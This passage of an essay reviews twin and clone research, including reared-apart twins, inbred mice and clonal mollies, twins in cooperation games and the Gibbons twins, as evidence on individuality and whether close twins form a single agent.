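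The 1990 article left out the IQ results for fraternal twins, and Joseph accuses the team of withholding figures that would have undermined its conclusion. Bouchard answers that there were only 30 fraternal pairs at the time and that the article set out to replicate earlier work on identical twins. Later figures, from 74 identical and 52 fraternal pairs, gave correlations of 0.62 and 0.50 on one IQ test. By the usual formulas, these imply a heritability of only 0.24 and a shared-environment effect of 0.38, which is odd for twins who did not share a home. Joseph concludes that the study found no evidence of genetic influence on IQ. The difference between the correlations was not statistically significant, but even a large genetic effect could easily go undetected in samples this small.

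Joseph also points to cohort effects, the similarities between people who live through the same period in the same culture. Bouchard replies that the team corrected scores for age and sex, and that people of the same age don't all have the same IQ. But this correction would not remove differences between countries. If Americans were on average more religious than the English, two twins raised in the United States would both score above the average of the mixed sample, and their correlation would rise even if they had nothing else in common.

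The correlations for twins raised apart probably overstate somewhat how alike shared genes make people who have had no contact. A newer project may give cleaner results. Segal has been following nearly 20 pairs of young Chinese twins adopted by different families, along with about 50 pairs adopted together. Researchers can observe these children as they grow up, instead of relying on adults' memories of childhood. Early results suggest that genes influence how infants adapt to adoption, including how much they cry and cling, but the children were too young for researchers to learn much about their values.

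### Similar temperaments and opposed loyalties

Jack and Oskar, another Minnesota pair, had unusually different childhoods. They were born in Trinidad in 1933 to a Romanian Jewish father and a German Catholic mother, who separated six months later. Jack stayed in British-ruled Trinidad and grew up Jewish. Oskar went to Germany, where he grew up Catholic and took part in the Hitler Youth. Oskar feared that people would discover his Jewish background and became strongly pro-German, while Jack, who had the same fear about his German background, became strongly pro-British.

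Segal reports that the two were alike in ability and personality, and believes they handled fear in the same way. The similarity in how they handled fear calls for the same caution as the Jims' matches, since many frightened boys with a family secret would try to fit in. But if Segal is right, the same temperament led the brothers to support opposite sides in a world war.

They first met at 20, in Germany, and parted coolly, with no plan to meet again. Their wives kept in touch, and the brothers came to Minnesota in their forties. As they talked about their childhoods, each realised he would have grown up with the views he now loathed if they had swapped places.

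## Cloned animals raised alike: differences without different genes or surroundings

Jack and Oskar attributed their opposed loyalties to their upbringings. Twins who grow up in one home also differ, and the obvious explanation is that their experiences differ too, as when only one has a kind teacher or a bad illness. If different experiences were the whole explanation, two individuals with the same genes and exactly the same surroundings would turn out the same. Nobody can give two children the same life, but researchers have come close to doing it with animals.

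### Inbred mice in one enclosure

Breeders produce inbred mice by mating close relatives for many generations, until the animals in a strain are almost as genetically alike as clones. Freund and colleagues (2013; reprinted with notes in Science in the Classroom as *New neurons stand out from the crowd*) put 40 four-week-old inbred females in one large enclosure for three months. The enclosure was six feet square and six feet tall, according to National Geographic, and held tubes, nesting boxes, flower pots and other toys. Each mouse carried a radio tag, and 20 antennas recorded where it went.

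The researchers measured how evenly each mouse used the space, which they called its roaming entropy. If pᵢ is the share of time a mouse spends near antenna i, the entropy is −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ. A mouse that stayed at one antenna would score 0, one that split its time equally between two would score 0.69, and one that split it equally among all 20 would score 3.00. A mouse that ran back and forth all night in one corner would still have a low score.

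Freund and colleagues split the experiment into four periods and kept a running total of each mouse's scores. By the end, the variance of these totals (the average squared distance from the mean) was 22 times what it had been after the first period. This increase overstates how far the mice drifted apart, because if every mouse had repeated its first score in each period, all the totals would have quadrupled and the variance would still have risen 16-fold.

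The same data contain better evidence of drift. A mouse's first score did not reliably predict how fast its total rose afterwards, so most of the later differences were new. A follow-up with 38 mice, *Individual behavioral trajectories shape whole-brain connectivity in mice*, used average nightly scores instead of running totals, and the differences between mice still grew over 12 weeks. Some mice kept roaming widely while others settled into smaller ranges.

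The mice's brains differed too. Those that had roamed more evenly had more new neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation. The correlation was 0.46, which means that roaming accounted for about a fifth of the variation in new neurons. The sheer amount of movement showed no clear link, so variety of experience may matter more than exercise. Whether the new neurons help to cause the differences in behaviour is still an open question, according to *What Is Adult Hippocampal Neurogenesis Good for?*

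Körholz, Zocher and colleagues (2018), in *Selective increases in inter-individual variability in response to environmental enrichment*, compared 40 mice in an enriched enclosure with 40 in standard cages and found that the enriched group varied more, but only in some traits. Surroundings also differed between mice in the same enclosure, because each lived with 39 others. For example, a mouse that lost its place in a nesting box spent the night in different conditions from the mouse that took it.

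### Clonal fish in separate tanks

The Amazon molly is an all-female fish species that produces clones. A mother needs sperm from a related species to start her eggs developing, but the male's DNA does not enter the offspring. The young need no parental care, so they can live apart from birth, which removes social differences.

Bierbach, Laskowski and Wolf (2017), in *Behavioural individuality in clonal fish arises despite near-identical rearing conditions*, raised 94 of these fish. They housed 31 alone from birth, 31 after a week in groups of four sisters, and 32 after four weeks in such groups. All the fish had compartments of the same size, the same food and almost the same temperature. Sponge walls blocked their view of each other but let water through, because fish that grow up in complete isolation can behave abnormally. At seven weeks, the researchers put each fish in an unfamiliar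 round tank on four different days and measured how far it swam in five minutes.

They reported repeatability, the share of the variation in behaviour that comes from lasting differences between individuals. If the clones had been interchangeable, it would have been 0. It was 0.35 both for fish that had always lived alone and for those with a week of company, and 0.29 for those with four weeks. The estimates are imprecise (the 95% interval for the isolated fish runs from 0.13 to 0.52), but they show no sign that company made the fish more individual. The clones also varied about as much as fish of a parent species that reproduces sexually.

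A repeatability of 0.35 means that two tests of the same fish correlate at about 0.35, so one test is a poor guide to a fish's character. The average of four tests should correlate with the average of another four at (4 × 0.35)/(1 + 3 × 0.35), or about 0.68, because averaging partly cancels out passing moods and chance events.

To find out when the differences began, Laskowski, Bierbach and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence and development of behavioral individuality in clonal fish*, photographed 26 mollies every three seconds, 11 hours a day, for their first 70 days. Swimming speed already had a repeatability of 0.65 on the first day. That figure comes from comparing hours within a single day, so it is not directly comparable with the 0.35 from tests on separate days. Over the next ten weeks the fish's speeds diverged, and those that were fast in the first week tended to be fast in the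 last.

In the largest of these fish experiments, *Born This Way*, Gallagher, Perkes and colleagues (2026) followed 107 mollies from 13 mothers for 28 days. Some lived in water carrying the scent of a predatory fish that the researchers fed a small molly twice a week. These mollies swam more slowly and stayed closer to shelter, but they differed from each other as much as the unexposed fish did.

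Surprisingly, the mother's identity accounted for 66% of the variation in swimming speed, while lasting differences between individual fish accounted for only 6%. For time spent near shelter, the mother's identity accounted for 2% and individual differences for 27%. Laskowski and colleagues had found no effect of mothers on speed, but they had only eight mothers. All 13 mothers in the new experiment were clones from similar conditions, and their swimming did not predict their daughters'. Something else sisters shared, perhaps in the eggs, must have made their speeds similar.

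Individual Amazon mollies differ less in speed than the earlier experiments suggested, because much of the difference is between families. Their use of shelter is stronger evidence of individuality, since sisters with the same genes and the same mother behaved differently. Gallagher and colleagues conclude that individuality begins before birth, but their measurements fit that conclusion only loosely, because repeatability was low at first and rose over the four weeks.

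### Chance in development

Animals with the same genome can develop differently, partly because molecules inside a cell meet partly at random. A gene may therefore become active slightly earlier in one embryo than in its clone. Chemical marks on the DNA, which affect how active genes are, can also differ. Nerve cells then grow and connect in slightly different patterns. *Reproductive individuality of clonal fish raised in near-identical environments* gives several examples of differences between genetically identical animals, including fruit flies that differ in whether they tend to turn left or right.

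*Nonshared environment* (Plomin, 2022) describes an experiment that tested whether differences in the womb could be responsible instead. Researchers split mouse embryos to make identical twins, then implanted some pairs together in one foster mother and, for other pairs, each twin in a separate foster mother. The twins that had shared a womb were no more alike than those that had not.

That result is compatible with the large effect of mothers in the fish. Both halves of a split embryo come from one egg, so whatever the mother put into the egg reaches both twins. Amazon mollies do not feed their embryos through a placenta, which makes the egg a likely route for a mother's influence. In mice, mothers can also affect their pups after birth. *Natural variations in maternal behavior shape anxiety and hippocampal neurogenesis in offspring* reports that ordinary differences in maternal care were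 associated with differences in the behaviour and new neurons of genetically alike pups.

### Small differences that grow

Small differences between clones can grow. A slightly bolder mouse explores further and finds more food, and the food and the experience make it bolder still. Its clone stays near the nest and learns less about the rest of the cage. Eventually the two live in different surroundings within the same cage.

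Whether a gap grows depends on how much of it carries over. Suppose two animals start out identical, and each week chance adds a random shock to the gap between them, equally likely to favour either one:

next week's gap = a × this week's gap + a new shock

If a is 0.5, old differences fade, and after ten weeks the typical gap is about 1.2 times the size of a single shock. If a is 1, nothing fades, and the typical gap is 3.2 times a shock. If a is 1.2, feedback makes old differences grow, and the typical gap is 9.2 times a shock. The growing differences among the fish therefore suggest feedback but don't prove it, since differences that merely persist also add up.

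An experiment with competing mice gives more direct evidence. Michigan Public's *Survival of the luckiest?* (2025) reports that the biologist Matthew Zipple and colleagues placed about a hundred genetically identical mice in outdoor enclosures with equal access to food and shelter, and followed them for 46 days. Only the males of this strain fight over territory. The males soon split into those that held resources and those that were shut out, while the females stayed similar to each other. By the end, the successful males were meeting about five times as many females as the unsuccessful ones.

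The researchers don't know which events first made the males differ. A plausible explanation is that one mouse happens to win a fight over food, grows bigger and is then more likely to win the next fight. Females have good and bad days too, but without competition a bad day has fewer consequences.

### Mutations after the egg divides

Copying errors in the growing embryo also make identical twins differ. These early mutations average 5.2 per pair. Jónsson and colleagues (2021) traced them in *Differences between germline genomes of monozygotic twins* by sequencing the twins and their parents, spouses and children. The parents' DNA helped show which mutations were new, and the children's showed which ones reached a twin's eggs or sperm.

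About 15% of twins had a substantial number of mutations that the other twin lacked. This can happen when a twin descends from a single early cell, because that cell's mutations then appear throughout the twin's body and may be missing from the other's.

Such a small number of mutations will usually have no noticeable effect on behaviour, though a single mutation in an important gene could matter a great deal. Scimex's *Identical twins no longer genetically identical early in development* reports the researchers' suggestion that such mutations may help explain why only one twin in a pair has autism. Cells also keep acquiring mutations throughout life, but Plomin notes that searches for extra mutations in the affected twin, mostly in blood, have had limited success. Mutations probably explain some striking cases but little of the ordinary difference between twins.

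### Why children in one family differ

In 1987 Plomin and the psychologist Denise Daniels asked why children in the same family are so different. Genetic differences explain part of the variation between ordinary siblings, but not between identical twins. The non-shared environment, calculated as one minus the correlation between identical twins and therefore including measurement error, accounts for around half of the variation in personality. Plomin and Daniels suspected that much of this variation came from experiences that only one child had, such as harsher treatment by a parent.

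To confirm this, a researcher has to show that parents treat siblings differently and that this treatment is linked to how the children turn out. The link must also hold after accounting for genes, since a parent may be harsher with a child who was already difficult. Identical twins are ideal for this last check because genes can explain hardly any of the difference between them.

Researchers looking for the environmental differences that make siblings differ have found very little. In *Three Laws of Behavior Genetics and What They Mean* (2000), Turkheimer cites a review of 43 studies in which measured differences in siblings' environments typically explained less than 2% of the variation in outcomes. Plomin describes a later analysis of 4,000 twin pairs, in which parents' ratings of many aspects of the environment, from preschool to adolescence, predicted 0.2% of the non-shared variation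 in the behaviour problems that the twins reported at 21. Single large events rarely explained much either. When researchers interviewed pairs of identical twins in which only one twin had had major depression, just one pair traced the difference to a single event, a motorcycle accident.

Plomin and Daniels mentioned a "gloomy prospect", that the important influences might be unsystematic accidents, but set it aside as a dead end for research. Turkheimer thinks it is true. In his view, an event's effect on a child depends on the child's genes, earlier experiences and everything else going on at the time, so the causes are too numerous and entangled to list, and an event that happens to both twins can still make them less alike.

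Suppose their parents' divorce makes one twin a point more anxious and the other a point less. The twins are two points further apart, though they went through the same divorce. If, across many families, divorce raises anxiety by a point in half the children and lowers it by a point in the other half, its average effect is zero. A study of these families would show no correlation between divorce and anxiety, even though divorce changed every child.

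Some researchers still expect to find systematic causes. *Differences in Parenting Behavior are Systematic Sources of the Non-shared Environment* argues that parenting is one such cause of children's emotional and behavioural problems. Plomin objects that in studies with positive findings on parenting, the same person, usually a parent, tends to rate both the parenting and the child, and that the effects disappear when different people do the rating. He allows that wearable devices and online records might one day pick up thousands of tiny influences that questionnaires miss.

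Plomin now takes the gloomy prospect seriously, and adds that much of the randomness may arise inside the body. The animal experiments make this more believable, because fish in separate tanks developed lasting differences even though they had no parents, teachers or friends to treat them differently. It is unknown how much of the variation between human twins has the same source.

### Different behaviour and separate agents

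Clones that start out alike do not necessarily keep the same dispositions, because each body goes through different chance events, much as copies of a language model accumulate different contexts. This is awkward for the view that enough likeness makes one agent. If two clones began life above the required threshold of likeness and later fell below it, they would have to change from one agent into two at that point, even if nothing had changed in how they were connected or how each controlled its own body.

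However, their differences do not prove that they are separate agents, because a single agent's behavior can also vary. Among the mollies that had always lived alone, the variance between tests of the same fish was about twice the variance between fish. A fish that swam far on Monday and hardly moved on Wednesday was still one fish, just as a person who is bold at work and shy at parties is still one person.

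## Twins playing games with each other: cooperation and unspoken coordination

Psychologists have used games to see whether twins help each other, compete or guess each other's choices. In a game, each twin's result depends on the other's choice. Researchers need a task like this to find out how twins act towards each other, because questionnaires and behavioural tests record what each twin is like alone.

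### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Suppose twins Ana and Eva play for points. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, she gets 5 and her sister gets 0. Ana scores more by defecting, whatever Eva does. She gets 5 instead of 3 if Eva cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if Eva defects. The same is true for Eva. But if both defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 3 she would have got if both had cooperated.

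Playing repeatedly changes the incentives, because a player who defects may face retaliation. Suppose Eva cooperates until Ana defects, and Eva then defects in every later round. After three rounds, Ana has 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 points if she defected from the start, compared with 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 if she cooperated throughout. Two entirely selfish players may therefore cooperate in a long game, so cooperation alone doesn't show that twins care about each other. Comparing identical with fraternal pairs is more informative, since both face the same incentives.

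Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, compared 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from almost 11 to 82, as each twin played a series of rounds against the co-twin. The researchers predicted that closer genetic relatives would cooperate more, and identical pairs did cooperate in more rounds than fraternal pairs. Twin type was also associated with how well cooperation lasted from one round to the next. In a repeated game, one defection can set off a run of retaliation, so lasting cooperation requires both players to resist the temptation to defect or to forgive a lapse.

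Other tasks have given similar results. In her doctoral research, Segal found that young identical twins cooperated more than fraternal twins on joint tasks. Identical twins were also better at completing a puzzle together, although all the children in that study could complete one alone.

### Matching answers without talking

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the players' interests partly conflict. In other games, the players have the same interests and only need to make the same choice, but they can't communicate. The economist Thomas Schelling called this tacit coordination. For example, when two people lose each other in a shop, each has to guess where the other will wait.

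In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, Segal, McGuire and colleagues (2008) tested 53 identical pairs, 85 fraternal pairs and 42 pairs of "virtual twins", all aged 7 to 13. Virtual twins are unrelated children of nearly the same age who have been raised together from infancy, so they help to show what growing up together can do without shared genes.

*Fullerton Virtual Twin Study* (Segal, McGuire and colleagues, 2012) describes the two sets of instructions under which the children answered the questions. Under one, each child simply answered, and under the other, each answered as if the pair had discussed the question and agreed. Identical twins had the most matching answers under both.

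The difference between the instructions matters because twins can match without trying. If Ana and Eva both love orchids, both will write "orchid" when asked to name a flower. The first set of answers measures this likeness. Under the second instructions, Ana may write "rose" because she thinks Eva will expect her to choose the most obvious flower. Any additional matches show how much the pair gains by trying to coordinate.

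If identical twins match on six out of ten questions when answering for themselves and eight when coordinating, while fraternal twins go from four to six, the identical twins match more often but both groups gain two matches. To show that identical twins are better at coordinating, and not just more alike, researchers would have to find that they gain more than fraternal twins do.

The follow-up studies leave this open. McGuire, Marelich and colleagues (2014), in *Meeting of minds*, tested 43 identical and 34 fraternal pairs aged 12 to 59. Identical twins again matched more often than fraternal twins, and both kinds matched more often when they tried to. Both effects would appear even if trying helped every pair equally. Niculae, Segal and Marelich (2020), in *Twin Study of Tacit Coordination*, found the same two effects with open-ended prompts such as "name a book".

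Shared experience may also help twins coordinate. When Segal and colleagues asked pairs to list their friends, the lists overlapped by 82% for identical twins, 67% for same-sex fraternal twins and 62% for same-sex virtual twins. Children who share friends have probably also seen more of the same films and played more of the same games, so more of the same answers will seem obvious to both.

Two people can sometimes match more often by working out what the other will say than by having similar preferences. On an evenly split choice such as heads or tails, twins whose preferences correlate at 0.5 will match 67% of the time if each follows their own preference. Two strangers who both think "heads comes first, so we'll both say heads" will match every time.

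Tacit coordination falls between a common cause and a joint decision. Neither twin sees the other's answer, so if Eva changed hers at the last moment, Ana's would stay the same. But Ana chose her answer because of what she expected Eva to write. Twins who had never met could not use knowledge of each other in this way.

### Games against strangers

Economists have also used twins to study fairness and trust, but the twins in these experiments played against strangers. The results show how alike co-twins are, not how they treat each other.

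In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. Scientific American's *Fair Play in the Genes* describes an experiment by Wallace and colleagues in which 324 pairs of twins played for about $15. On average, people wanted at least a third of the money. The minimum one twin would accept helped predict the other's only in identical pairs. Wallace and colleagues attributed 42% of the variation to genes and the rest to the non-shared environment. This implies a correlation of about 0.42 between identical twins, who would then match 64% of the time on a choice that divides people evenly. *Substantial Heritability Underlies Fairness Norm Adaptation Capability and its Neural Basis* reports a similar heritability, 0.41, for people's initial idea of a fair offer.

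Cesarini and colleagues used the trust game in Sweden and the United States. The first player decides how much money to send to the second, which measures trust. The experimenter multiplies that amount, and the second player decides how much to return, which measures trustworthiness. According to *Heritability of decisions and outcomes of public goods games* (2015), the non-shared environment accounted for 68% to 82% of the variation in trust and 66% to 71% of the variation in trustworthiness. Those figures imply correlations between identical twins of only 0.18 to 0.34, or match rates of 56% to 61%.

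The same paper reports an experiment in which Japanese twins played a group version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player had 20 points and could put any number into a common fund. The experimenter multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally among four players, so players got back only 0.4 of each point they gave, although the group gained. Co-twins sat on opposite sides of the room and did not know who was in their group. When people had to decide without knowing what the others would give, genes and shared environment together accounted for only about 11% of the variation in how much they gave. This rose to about 22% when they decided how much to give if the others gave a lot.

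These low correlations partly reflect the noise in a single decision, but they also make it unlikely that similar dispositions fully explain why identical twins cooperate with each other. Suppose half of all people are cooperators. Among unrelated pairs, 25% will be two cooperators, 25% two defectors and 50% one of each. If identical twins match 60% of the time, 30% of pairs will be two cooperators and 30% two defectors. Similarity raises mutual cooperation and mutual defection equally, so half of the twins still cooperate.

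In a repeated game, similarity between twins could still raise total cooperation somewhat, because a cooperator paired with a defector soon stops cooperating. With these numbers, lasting cooperation would be possible in 30% of identical pairs instead of 25%. A large difference between the two kinds of twins would need some other cause.

### Why identical twins cooperate more

The researchers who predicted the difference relied on kin selection, a theory that the biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964. Natural selection can favour helping relatives because they are likely to carry copies of the helper's genes. By Hamilton's rule, this happens when

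C < rB

where C is the cost to the helper's reproduction, B is the benefit to the relative's, and r is how closely they are related, which is about 1 for identical twins and on average ½ for fraternal twins. Suppose that a sacrifice costs the helper three children and allows the relative to have four more. Selection would favour it between identical twins, because 3 is less than 1 × 4, but not between fraternal twins, because 3 is more than ½ × 4.

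Applied to the Prisoner's Dilemma, the rule gives a separate prediction for each kind of pair. If points stood for offspring, the value of each outcome to Ana's genes would be her own points plus r times Eva's:

| Outcome | Ana's points | Eva's points | Value to strangers (r = 0) | Value to fraternal twins (r = ½) | Value to identical twins (r = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.5 | 6 |
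| Only Ana defects | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Only Eva defects | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

If the points in the game were offspring, a stranger would always do better by defecting, a fraternal twin by doing the opposite of her sister, and an identical twin by always cooperating. But they aren't offspring, and people don't calculate relatedness before they choose. Identical twins are also so rare that evolution probably never shaped a special attitude towards them. At most, kin selection could have given people a general tendency to favour relatives, perhaps by making them warm to those who resemble them.

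Tornero, Sánchez-Romera and colleagues (2017), in *Altruistic Behavior among Twins*, tested the theory with higher stakes, though only in a telephone interview. They asked 1,443 Spanish twins, aged 47 to 73, to rate from 0 to 10 how much they agreed that they would sacrifice their life to save their twin's. Identical twins averaged 7.91 and same-sex fraternal twins 7.44. The two groups did not differ significantly in their willingness to hit or hurt someone who threatened or insulted their twin.

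Parents and relatives may expect identical twins to be closer, so the researchers also looked at twins whose families had mistaken their type. Identical twins whose families thought they were fraternal averaged 7.86, close to the 8.03 of those whose families were right. This suggests that the label was not responsible for identical twins' higher scores. The opposite check is much weaker, because only 28 fraternal twins believed they were identical. They averaged 7.68, between the other fraternal twins and the identical ones.

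The effect of relatedness was also small. Among same-sex twins, women scored about a point higher than men, more than twice the gap between identical and fraternal twins. Among fraternal twins, having a sister instead of a brother raised the average by about half a point, although brothers and sisters are on average equally close relatives. Tornero and colleagues suggest this is because a sister's children are more certain to be relatives than a brother's. The result is consistent with kin selection, but relatedness alone would not have predicted it.

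A study of younger twins, *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018), found that identical twins did no more for each other than fraternal twins did. The 883 twins, aged six and a half, worked first for themselves and then for their co-twin, or the reverse. When they worked for themselves, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins in how much they did, but when they worked for each other, both kinds were about equally alike. The researchers think the children were reciprocating, each doing roughly as much as they could expect in return.

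Emotional closeness is another explanation, and it is compatible with kin selection, because affection could be how kin selection leads relatives to help each other. *Meeting one's twin* (Segal, Hershberger and Arad, 2003) reports a survey of reunited twins from 44 identical and 33 fraternal pairs. In the survey, 80% of identical twins and about 60% of fraternal twins felt closer to or more familiar with their twin than with a best friend. Only 20% to 30% felt that way about the unrelated siblings they had grown up with. Twins who thought they looked more alike also tended to feel closer, but the amount of contact between them made little difference.

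Segal believes that identical twins are drawn together by noticing how alike they are. The excitement of finding a lost twin may also have contributed, though it would have affected identical and fraternal pairs alike. Among other siblings, emotional closeness seems to matter most when they aren't related by blood. In *Biologically Costly Altruism Depends on Emotional Closeness*, Bressan, Colarelli and Cavalieri (2009) found that costly help depended on closeness among step-siblings but not among half or full siblings.

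Identical twins may also be better at predicting each other, because Ana can ask what she would do in Eva's place and be right more often than she would be about a stranger. This would clearly help them coordinate without communicating. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, being sure that Eva will cooperate gives a selfish Ana no reason to do the same, since she would get 5 points by defecting. (Decision theorists disagree about whether this changes when the other player is an exact copy.) Prediction helps more in a repeated game, where Ana may cooperate because she trusts Eva to keep cooperating. Segal and colleagues report that identical twins express more trust in each other than other siblings do.

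These explanations are hard to separate because identical twins are more closely related than fraternal twins, usually feel closer, and are more alike. The evidence that identical twins cooperate more is reasonably good, but the evidence that shared genes directly cause this is weak.

### Competition between identical twins

Identical twins sometimes compete more than fraternal twins. Loh and Elliott (1998), in *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, gave 31 identical and 24 fraternal pairs in Singapore, aged 7 to 9, a game in which they had to cooperate to win marbles. When only one twin could win at a time and they had to take turns, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had expected. When success always rewarded both twins, identical twins were markedly more competitive, fighting over which end of the apparatus each would use.

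The identical twins shared the goal of winning marbles, but each also wanted a particular place at the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither twin was clearly dominant, so on every trial they had to settle again who would get their way. Similarly, in a 1934 experiment, fraternal twins who thought they were equally good at a task competed intensely, while those who saw a clear difference in ability did not compete. The identical twins in that experiment were more accommodating, and the better twin would let the other catch up.

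Even perfect cooperation would not make two players a single agent. If Ana and Eva cared only about their combined score, they would value the four outcomes at 6, 5, 5 and 2, as in the last column of the table. Neither would be tempted to defect, and they would no longer be in a Prisoner's Dilemma, even if the experimenter kept separate scores. But each would still make her own choice, and if Eva misunderstood the rules and defected, Ana's cooperation would not correct the mistake.

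## Twins who speak and act together: June and Jennifer Gibbons and the case for shared agency

Some identical twins act together so closely that it is hard to tell which of them made a decision. The best-known are June and Jennifer Gibbons, who grew up in Britain and for most of their youth spoke to almost nobody but each other. In *The Silent Twins* (1986), the journalist Marjorie Wallace tells their story using interviews and their diaries, which ran to more than a million words. If twins with separate bodies can share a single will, a pair like this should be among the most likely to do so.

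### A childhood in step

June was born in Aden in April 1963, ten minutes before Jennifer. Their parents came from Barbados, and their father's job in the Royal Air Force took the family to Yorkshire, Devon and finally Haverfordwest in west Wales. Both girls were slow to talk and hard to understand. The BBC's *Broadmoor* reports that June, in a podcast when she was 60, said they stopped talking because nobody understood them, and that people then ridiculed and bullied them. Much of the bullying was racist. According to NZ Herald, teachers in Wales let the twins leave school five minutes early to escape it, instead of disciplining the bullies.

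The twins did talk to their younger sister, Rosie, and to one school friend, who found their speech fast and strange but soon got used to it. They chattered constantly with each other, in English so rapid and distorted that their mother understood only an occasional word.

They also moved together. Wallace describes how their headmaster saw them walking home in a slow goose-step, one ten yards behind the other, and followed them through the town by car to see how long they would keep it up. Evan Davies, a child psychiatrist, watched them sit side by side on a settee, cross their legs and raise their teacups in perfect time. He noticed how slowly they did it and thought that neither twin wanted to move first.

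The twins' slowness is a clue to how they moved together. If Davies was right, each twin was watching her sister and holding back, which takes two people who could each have moved first. A person who claps does not have to slow down so that each hand can wait for the other.

### Crime, Broadmoor and Jennifer's death

The twins left school at 16, shut themselves in their bedroom and set out to become writers. They pooled their unemployment benefit to pay £700 towards printing June's novel, *The Pepsi-Cola Addict*. At 18 they took up with some American brothers who lived nearby, and drank and sniffed glue with them. After the brothers moved away, the twins spent five weeks stealing, breaking windows and setting fires, and burned down a tractor showroom. Wallace told NZ Herald that the crimes were revenge on the brothers. June told the BBC that she and Jennifer were trying to get help.

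Police caught the twins breaking into a college and found a confession in their diaries. In May 1982 both pleaded guilty to 16 joint charges of burglary, theft and arson. June had expected a sentence of about six months, but the judge sent the twins, then 19, indefinitely to Broadmoor, a high-security psychiatric hospital, where they stayed for 11 years.

On 9 March 1993 a minibus took the twins to a less secure clinic in Wales. Jennifer fell ill during the move and died that evening, aged 29. An inquest found that she had died naturally of acute myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle.

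Shortly before the move, Jennifer had told Wallace that she was going to die, and June had nodded. Wallace believes that the twins had a pact, and that both thought neither could be free until the other was dead. Jennifer may instead have made the prediction simply because she felt very ill. Hospital staff said that she had barely eaten for weeks and had vomited several times the day before she left.

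### Rivalry in the diaries

The diaries are unusually good evidence. Wallace checked them against other people's memories, and several times, when the two conflicted, the other person admitted that the diary was right. But most readers know the diaries only through the passages Wallace chose, and she has a taste for the dramatic, calling the twins' relationship a "mystic bondage".

Even so, they leave little doubt that each twin wanted things for herself. June and Jennifer envied each other's looks and writing. Their jealousy grew worse after Jennifer, and then June, slept with the same boy. During a fight that summer, June held Jennifer's head under water in a stream and let go only when she saw someone walking past. The two then collapsed on the bank and declared their love for each other. Like the brothers in Galton's letters who courted the same woman, they competed partly because their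 tastes were so alike.

Mills (1993), in *Love-hate relationship hid them from world*, quotes a line June wrote in 1982: "Without my shadow would I die?" June then asked whether she would gain life instead, and concluded that the answer seemed to be freedom. Roelofs argues in *Rational Agency without Self-Knowledge* that a group could in principle act rationally even if its members thought only in terms of "we" and did not know which member they were. June, by contrast, knew which twin she was and was wondering how to live without the other.

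It is less clear whether one twin controlled the other. Ann Treharne, a speech therapist who treated the twins in 1977, could see that June was "dying to tell me things." Treharne was convinced that Jennifer stopped her, although she could barely detect a movement of Jennifer's eyes. Most observers thought Jennifer was the leader. Davies thought June was, but later admitted that he could never tell them apart. All of them were guessing about two girls who would not talk to them, and some of the guesses were hostile, as when one teacher counted Jennifer among the four evil children he had met in thirty years.

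Wallace's first visit to Broadmoor gives a better indication. The hospital had put the twins in separate blocks, so Jennifer could not have been signalling to June. Yet June would start to tell Wallace something and then suddenly gag. By then, at least, June was enforcing the silence on herself. She may have done so out of loyalty to her sister or fear of her, but in either case both twins had the rule in their heads, which is how two people can act together while apart.

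Two months after Jennifer's death, June said, "At long last I am all June and not part of Jennifer." Wallace thought she was getting stronger all the time. June left hospital in 1994, settled in Pembrokeshire and kept writing. If the twins had had only one will between them, losing Jennifer should have damaged June's ability to decide and act. June told the BBC that she still lives for her sister and that whatever she sees and does, Jennifer does too, a loyalty she has kept up by herself for thirty years.

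### Speaking in unison

The Gibbons twins' slow movements gave them time to adjust to each other. Speech allows much less time, which is why Bridgette and Paula Powers, identical twins from Queensland, seem so uncanny. KIOS's *These Australian twins have gone viral after speaking in synch* (2025) reports that they became famous worldwide after a television interview about a carjacking that involved their mother. They answered the questions together, in the same words.

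The sisters have had a great deal of practice. Inside Edition's *Australian Twins Talking in Unison During News Interview Speak Out* (2025) reports that at 47 they dress alike, share a bedroom and work together at their bird rescue centre. In an earlier interview, quoted by Mamamia, they claimed they had never spent more than ten minutes apart. They deny rehearsing and say they don't know how they speak together; it "just happens automatically".

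Sportskeeda points out that in the recording, one of the Powers sisters started a sentence and the other caught up partway through, so they finished together. The second sister seems to have been following the first very quickly. People can repeat speech almost as they hear it, and a listener who knows the speaker well can often guess how a sentence will end. The sisters were describing the same event, probably in phrases they had both used for decades, so most guesses would have been right.

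That explanation is plausible but unproven. Asking the sisters the same unexpected question in separate rooms would be an easy test. If their wording diverged, they must normally rely on hearing each other. If it matched, similar habits of speech might still explain a short answer. Speaking in unison also doesn't show that the sisters are a single agent, since singers in a choir produce the same words at the same moment and each can still stop.

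### De Bres on sharing a mind, a will and an identity

In *Both one and yet distinct*, the philosopher de Bres gives "a qualified yes" to the idea that she and her twin, Julia, share personhood. She used to think it obvious that they were two people. They have different personalities and live 19 hours apart by plane, and she feels nothing when someone steps on Julia's foot. She now argues that close twins can share a mind, agency and an identity.

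De Bres's argument about minds starts from a 1998 paper by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who proposed that a process counts as thinking if it does the job that thinking does, wherever it happens. On their view, a phone and a brain form a single system for thinking if the person uses the phone's calculator as others use mental arithmetic and the phone is a reliable part of that person's life. De Bres says the same can be true of another person. She has a poor memory for detail, so she asks Julia about their childhood, and this feels much like searching her own memory. She also cites the psychologist Daniel Wegner, who studied how couples divide up what they need to remember and so recall more together than either could alone.

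Unlike a calculator, Julia has plans of her own. She can refuse to answer or leave out something embarrassing, so whenever de Bres consults her, Julia also has to decide to help. Sharing a memory does not determine what each person will do with it. Two business partners could keep all their records in one notebook and use it to plot against each other.

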